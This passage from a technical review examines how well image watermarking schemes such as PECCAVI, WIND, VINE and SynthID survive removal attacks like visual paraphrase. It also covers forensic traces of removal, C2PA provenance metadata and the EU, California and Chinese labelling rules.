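| Scheme | PSNR (dB) | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoDiac | 28.5 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| PECCAVI with XRAI | 29.6 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| PECCAVI with MSI-Net | 30.6 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| PECCAVI with Vanilla Integrated | 31.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

PECCAVI's advantage depends on the saliency detector. With the weakest one, it does worse than ZoDiac at s = 0.1 and about the same at s = 0.2. Dixit and colleagues report a PSNR above 30 dB in their CVPR abstract, but the version of PECCAVI with the best detection scores falls just short of that.

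A larger problem is that PECCAVI's scoring can give unmarked images high scores. The detector checks every patch in several channels of the latent and reports the highest score. If each score is 1 − p, a single test on an unmarked image averages 0.5, but the best of k independent tests averages k/(k + 1). That is 0.83 for five tests and 0.92 for twelve, and 0.92 is also PECCAVI's score at s = 0.1. A threshold that gives one test a 1% false-positive rate gives twelve independent tests a rate of about 11%.

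A designer can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each patch, but Dixit and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, which would show whether they did. The 0.69 from the weakest version suggests that the real baseline was lower than in these examples, if that version searched as many patches. Scores for unmarked images under the same search would show what the baseline was.

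The tests also stop at s = 0.2, half the strength that human raters preferred in 2024. PECCAVI chooses its regions using the same kind of attack that the tests then apply, so a different way of redrawing might disturb them more. Marking also takes a lot of computation because each image needs five paraphrases before the watermarking begins. The team estimates that marking takes about 25% more computation than ZoDiac and a hundred times as much as Watermark Anything.

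### WIND, VINE and provable defences

WIND, introduced in *Hidden in the Noise*, uses an image's starting noise as the watermark. The owner derives the noise for each image from a secret and an index number, then generates the image from it. To check an image, the owner inverts the diffusion process to estimate the starting noise and looks for the closest match among all the noise patterns in use. An added ring pattern can narrow the search to a smaller group. Each noise pattern consists of 16,384 random numbers, and two unrelated patterns almost never resemble each other, so even a faint resemblance is strong evidence of the watermark.

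The team regenerated watermarked images up to 50 times without captions. The similarity between the original and recovered noise fell from 0.89 before the attack to 0.49 after 10 rounds and 0.12 after 50, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. WIND still identified the right noise from 10,000 candidates every time.

This tests identification, not detection at a fixed false-positive rate, because the program only has to rank the right candidate first. The threshold of 0.5 that the paper discusses elsewhere would miss the average image after ten rounds. A lower threshold looks feasible, though. Similarities between unrelated noises had a standard deviation of 0.008, so 0.12 is still about 15 standard deviations above zero. (Another table gives 0.053, but with that much spread the right noise could not have won every time.)

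The result is more convincing than PECCAVI's, but it concerns a different attack. The first round lowered the similarity only from 0.89 to 0.82, so each round probably changed the image only slightly, and many slight changes are not the same test as one heavy redraw with a caption. Checking for the mark also requires the owner's private model. The team expects a capable enough attacker will still find a way to remove the mark.

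*CSGuard* (2026), which also ties its mark to the latent, reports detection rates of about 91% after regeneration with diffusion models and 87.5% with autoencoders.

*Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* introduces VINE, which adds a 100-bit watermark to existing images. To learn what AI editing does to an image, the researchers first added ring patterns at low, middle and high frequencies to 1,000 images and ran them through several editing models. Editing mostly wiped out the patterns at middle and high frequencies but left the low-frequency ones nearly intact.

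Training a watermark directly against these editors would have taken too much memory, so VINE's developers trained it against blurring, which affects the frequencies in a similar way. This pushed the mark into the low frequencies. They report that VINE outperforms earlier schemes under several kinds of editing, including regeneration. Dixit and colleagues' retest gave it a very low score, but that result is too doubtful to refute the claim. Relying on low frequencies still carries a risk, because the attack by Aistov and colleagues targets low frequencies in the latent. Aistov and colleagues advise designers to avoid concentrating a mark in any small, predictable region.

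There are also proofs on the defenders' side. In *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Lee and Chang (2026) consider attackers who can submit batches of images to a public detector. They show that such attackers can break an earlier defence by working out the single secret transformation it used to hide the detector's decision boundary. Their own scheme uses a fresh transformation for every image, and they prove that no efficient attacker can then do meaningfully better than someone who adds random noise √2 times as large.

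This is consistent with the removal theorem, because enough random noise still erases the mark. The guarantee rules out erasing it with a small, well-aimed change, but visual paraphrase makes a large change to the latent and depends on viewers accepting the resulting picture.

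## What removal means for deployed watermarks and provenance rules

Erasing a watermark is not enough to make an image pass as ordinary, because the removal may leave a forensic trace, a statistical sign that the image has been through a removal process. A platform or newsroom could look for that trace instead of the watermark. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, found strong traces in the output of all six removal attacks they examined.

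### Forensic traces

For each attack, Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a separate neural network to tell ordinary images from images that had been through that attack. At a threshold chosen for a false-positive rate of 1%, every network detected at least 99% of the attacked images. They also checked that the networks weren't relying on something trivial like file size, which partly separated the two groups for one attack. After they re-saved every image in an uncompressed format, file size was no better than guessing, but the network did as well as before.

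Zhao and colleagues' caption-free regeneration was the closest of the six to visual paraphrase. It removed the watermark from only 2 of 186 images, yet the network recognised 99.8% of its outputs, so redrawing can evidently leave a trace even when the watermark survives.

Goonatilake and Ateniese then ran 150 marked images through each of five attacks, leaving out the sixth because its code was not public. A full success had to escape the watermark detector, stay within a set perceptual distance of the marked picture, and escape the forensic network. Only 1 of the 750 outputs did all three:

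| Attack | Mark removed | Picture kept | Both | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct optimisation of the pixels | 150 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Regeneration with detailed guidance | 96 | 150 | 96 | 0 |
| Regeneration without a caption | 1 | 150 | 1 | 0 |
| Changes to the latent | 150 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Random walk of small edits | 150 | 64 | 64 | 1 |

In every row, one of the two columns before "both" is the full 150, so the "both" column follows from them. By the usual standard, which ignores traces, 317 of the 750 attempts succeeded, and the forensic test reduced that to one. The other 433 had already failed, so "1 in 750" somewhat exaggerates what the forensic test adds.

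Visual paraphrase was not among the six attacks. It probably leaves a trace too, because it redraws the picture in much the same way. But Goonatilake and Ateniese trained each network on thousands of examples of the attack it was meant to detect, and they don't claim that their detectors would recognise an unfamiliar one.

A positive result for a visual paraphrase would also be hard to interpret. People use image-to-image generation to restyle their own pictures, so a detector might correctly report that AI had redrawn an image without showing that anyone meant to remove a watermark. Goonatilake and Ateniese tested lighter, harmless versions of the generative steps in five attacks, and the networks flagged between 0.4% and 4% of the results at their default threshold. Harmless edits as heavy as the attacks might be flagged far more often. Goonatilake and Ateniese advise treating the scores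 as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of wrongdoing.

When laundered images are rare, even a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can flag more ordinary images than laundered ones. Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, 1,000 of them laundered, and its detector catches 99% of those. It flags 990 laundered images and 9,990 of the 999,000 ordinary ones, so a flagged image has only about a 9% chance of being laundered.

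A stricter threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1% reduces the number of false alarms to 999, but it can also miss more attacked images. At that rate, a single network trained on all six attacks caught 82% of outputs, which would give 824 true alarms. But platforms often recompress uploads, and JPEG compression can weaken the trace. For the pixel-optimisation attack, moderate compression cut detection at the 0.1% rate from 98% to 28%. Goonatilake and Ateniese suggest that training on compressed images could recover some of the loss, though they have not tried it.

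Attackers can also adapt. When Goonatilake and Ateniese altered the outputs of one regeneration attack to fool a particular detector, 99.97% of the altered images got past it at its default threshold. A newly trained detector then separated the altered images from ordinary ones perfectly. Defenders may therefore catch up if they can collect fresh samples and train a new detector on them, but not if they keep using the old one unchanged.

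Goonatilake and Ateniese proved that removal need not leave traces in an idealised model, where an image consists of content that must stay and detail that can vary without harming the picture. If a remover keeps the content and replaces the marked detail with detail drawn from the same distribution as in clean images of that content, its outputs are statistically identical to clean images. No test can then flag them more often than clean images, however much computing power it uses. Nobody knows how to build such a remover for a real image generator, but diffusion models approximate one when they fill in new detail, and better models may come closer.

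A simpler way to avoid suspicion is to crop and resize the image, which can erase a watermark of the kind Goonatilake and Ateniese tested, according to work they cite. A detector might notice these edits, but so many people crop their pictures that the edits would not show an intent to remove a watermark.

### SynthID

Barman and colleagues could not test SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, so their scores don't measure how well it survives visual paraphrase. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that adds the mark to a finished image and another that detects it. By then Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. SynthID keeps the marked image visually close to the original, which makes it a pixel-level watermark covered by the removal theorem. The theorem doesn't establish whether a usable picture would remain after removal.

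Gowal and colleagues consider attackers who try to remove the watermark, forge it or steal the models behind it, and they list regeneration among the attackers' possible tools. They report making SynthID robust to weak, off-the-shelf regeneration models, such as autoencoders that compress and rebuild an image, but a diffusion model guided by a caption is a harder test.

The published scores for SynthID-O, an external version of SynthID, come from tests that applied 30 common edits, including crops, filters, compression and overlaid text, to 10,000 photographs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of each edit varied at random, and 99.72% when every edit was at its strongest. Watermark Anything, the next best scheme, scored 90.6% and 83.4%. None of the edits involved redrawing the picture with a generative model.

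Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to run at scale. Google keeps the models private and limits queries to the detector, which hinders attackers who need feedback from it. Visual paraphrase needs no feedback, so these defences would not stop it. Google can keep improving its detector after an image is in circulation, but no improvement can recover a signal that the redrawing has destroyed.

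A database of generated images might help in such cases. Gowal and colleagues explored storing a compact numerical description of each image, called a fingerprint, and searching for close matches later. A visual paraphrase is supposed to resemble the original, so a search might find the original even after the watermark has gone. However, storage costs money, and the number of false matches grows with the database. The search also depends on the company that made the original having kept its fingerprint.

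In August 2026 Google made the visible mark on Gemini's images, videos and songs optional, except in countries that require one. Invisible SynthID marks and provenance metadata stay in place, according to TechRadar's *You can now turn off visible watermarks for AI-made content in Gemini* (2026). The change gives little help to determined deceivers, who could already crop or paint over a logo. It has more effect when people share a picture without meaning to mislead, because without the mark viewers have to run a check to learn that it came from AI.

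### Metadata and watermarks

Provenance metadata is signed information about an image's origin, stored in the file but not in the pixels. The main standard is C2PA, maintained by an industry coalition of the same name. A C2PA record can state which program made an image and what edits followed. Its signature shows who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it since. A watermark usually can't show this in as much detail. But a screenshot doesn't copy the record, and many websites strip it from uploads. A watermark can survive both because it is in the pixels.

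Visual paraphrase can remove both an image's provenance record and its watermark. The redrawn image is a new file, so the record is lost unless the software copies it, and the new pixels may no longer contain the watermark.

An image's watermark and its provenance record can also disagree. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images, added an invisible watermark, and attached signed C2PA records that listed only an edit in a photo program. The records were valid because the standard lets a signer leave out the field that discloses AI generation, but the watermark still identified the images as AI-generated. Nemecek and colleagues signed the records with their own certificate, so the experiment shows a gap in the standard, not that a well-known company would sign a misleading record.

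Nemecek and colleagues propose checking an image's watermark and provenance record together, and flagging the image if the watermark indicates AI but the record does not. This sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including some they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. It works only while the watermark is readable. If someone paraphrases the image and then signs it, a checker finds a valid record and no watermark. Genuine photographs also lack AI watermarks, so this "observable absence", as Nemecek and colleagues call it, does not show that the image is AI-generated.

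### The rules in force

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate* (2026).

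The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how to comply. It starts from the premise that no single technique yet meets all four requirements, so signatories must mark images with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can use documented internal tests to show that their marks are good enough, and the authorities may review those tests. Forensic detection is optional. The code's signatories include Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and the European Commission (2026) has judged it adequate.

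The phrase about technical feasibility means a watermark that survives cropping and compression could count as "robust" even if it fails under heavy redrawing. It also allows the standard to rise, because a weaker mark becomes harder to defend if a company can add one that withstands visual paraphrase at reasonable cost.

The code deals with removal mainly through metadata. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, quotes a commitment to retain existing metadata marks, where feasible, when a signatory's AI system transforms an image. Signatories' terms of service must also forbid users from deliberately stripping metadata. These terms give a company grounds to close an account, but they can't stop someone from redrawing the image on a private computer. The Act separately requires people who use AI professionally, but not those who use it personally, to disclose deepfakes whether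 or not a watermark survives.

Signatories must also offer the public a free way to check for their marks, and by February 2027 they must make their detectors work together. That will help fact-checkers, who now have to try each company's detector in turn. Attackers may benefit too, since they could use the same service to check whether they have removed a mark.

California's law differs from the one described in the work on visual paraphrase. Barman and colleagues wrote that a California bill, AB 3211, mandates watermarking, and the 2026 follow-up repeats the claim but misprints the number as "AB 321". AB 3211 passed the state Assembly in 2024 but stalled in the Senate and never became law.

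The state did enact the AI Transparency Act, SB 942, that year. An amendment in 2025, AB 853, moved its start date from January to 2 August 2026. The act covers providers of generators with more than a million monthly users. These providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again as far as technically feasible. That wording is stricter than the EU's, and metadata alone would probably not meet it, but the act does not specifically require a watermark.

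California's rules on removal apply to companies. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled the disclosure in its system must revoke the licence within 96 hours. From 2027, the amendment also bars large online platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that meets recognised standards, where keeping it is feasible.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in the metadata. They encourage watermarks in the content but do not require them. Their rules on removal go further than the EU code's. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or supply tools that help others do so. Platforms must also check uploads for labels and mark a picture as suspected AI content if they find other signs of generation. A forensic trace could therefore lead a platform to mark a picture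 even after its original labels have gone.

### Generators without watermarks

Someone who wants to deceive people can avoid having to remove a watermark by using a generator that adds none. According to the visual paraphrase paper, removal still matters because the owners of proprietary models must mark their output by law, and people will want images from those models without the marks.

The reply is only partly convincing, because the attack requires a generator that doesn't mark its output. A service that follows the EU rules adds its own mark to any picture it redraws, so the new image is labelled again. An attacker with access to a model that leaves no mark could have used it to make the picture from the start.

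A proprietary model may still produce something the attacker's own model can't, such as a complicated scene or a convincing arrangement of people. A light redraw would keep much of that layout while the unmarked model supplied new detail. The visual paraphrase studies don't compare this approach with generating the image directly on the unmarked model, so it remains to be tested whether enough of the better model's quality survives to justify the extra work. Removal has a clearer purpose when the attacker wants one particular picture that already carries a watermark.

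Unmarked generators have been easy to find. Nemecek and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. The new laws should raise that share among commercial services, but they can't add watermarks to the output of models people have already downloaded. From 2027, California's amendment will bar websites that host AI models from knowingly offering generators that lack the required disclosures, but copies will remain on private computers and on sites beyond the state's reach.

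Provenance rules are better suited to labelling images from people who aren't trying to hide where the images came from, since someone determined to deceive can remove a watermark or never add one. Most other labels are lost by accident, such as when a website strips metadata or a friend crops a screenshot. A watermark that survives ordinary edits prevents much of this loss, even if visual paraphrase can erase it.

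For a newsroom, a detected mark is useful evidence that AI made a picture, provided that false positives and forgeries are rare. A missing mark is much weaker evidence that a picture is real. Suppose 30% of the images a newsroom receives are AI-generated and 80% of those carry a readable mark. About 8% of the images without a mark are AI-generated, including any whose mark someone deliberately removed.
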